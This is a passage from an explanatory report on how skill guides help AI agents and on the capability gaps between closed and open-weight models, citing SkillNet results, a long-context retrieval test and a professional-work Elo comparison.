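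Large collections of guides could cover more ground, but current agents use them poorly. *SkillNet* reports that agents benefited when researchers gave them the right skills, but did much less well with large collections from the public. Hard tasks gave agents more clues about which skills to look for, but they then struggled to combine several skills and carry out the steps in the order their dependencies required. Even the strongest closed and open agents had this weakness, so it limits what everyone gains from a shared library.

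Closed models also lead in some abilities that a guide probably cannot supply. Mozilla reports that the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41% on a test that requires finding several facts in a million-token text. A guide might tell DeepSeek to search the text in smaller pieces, which would help if its harness allowed that, but it would not change how well the model reads a long context.

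Closed models also lead in professional work. On one benchmark of such work, Claude Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of Kimi K3, so a judge comparing their work would prefer Fable 5's about 63% of the time. A firm that uses Kimi could write guides to its own reports and contracts, which might close the gap on those tasks. Fable 5 would keep its lead on work that had no guide, and it could also use the firm's guides.
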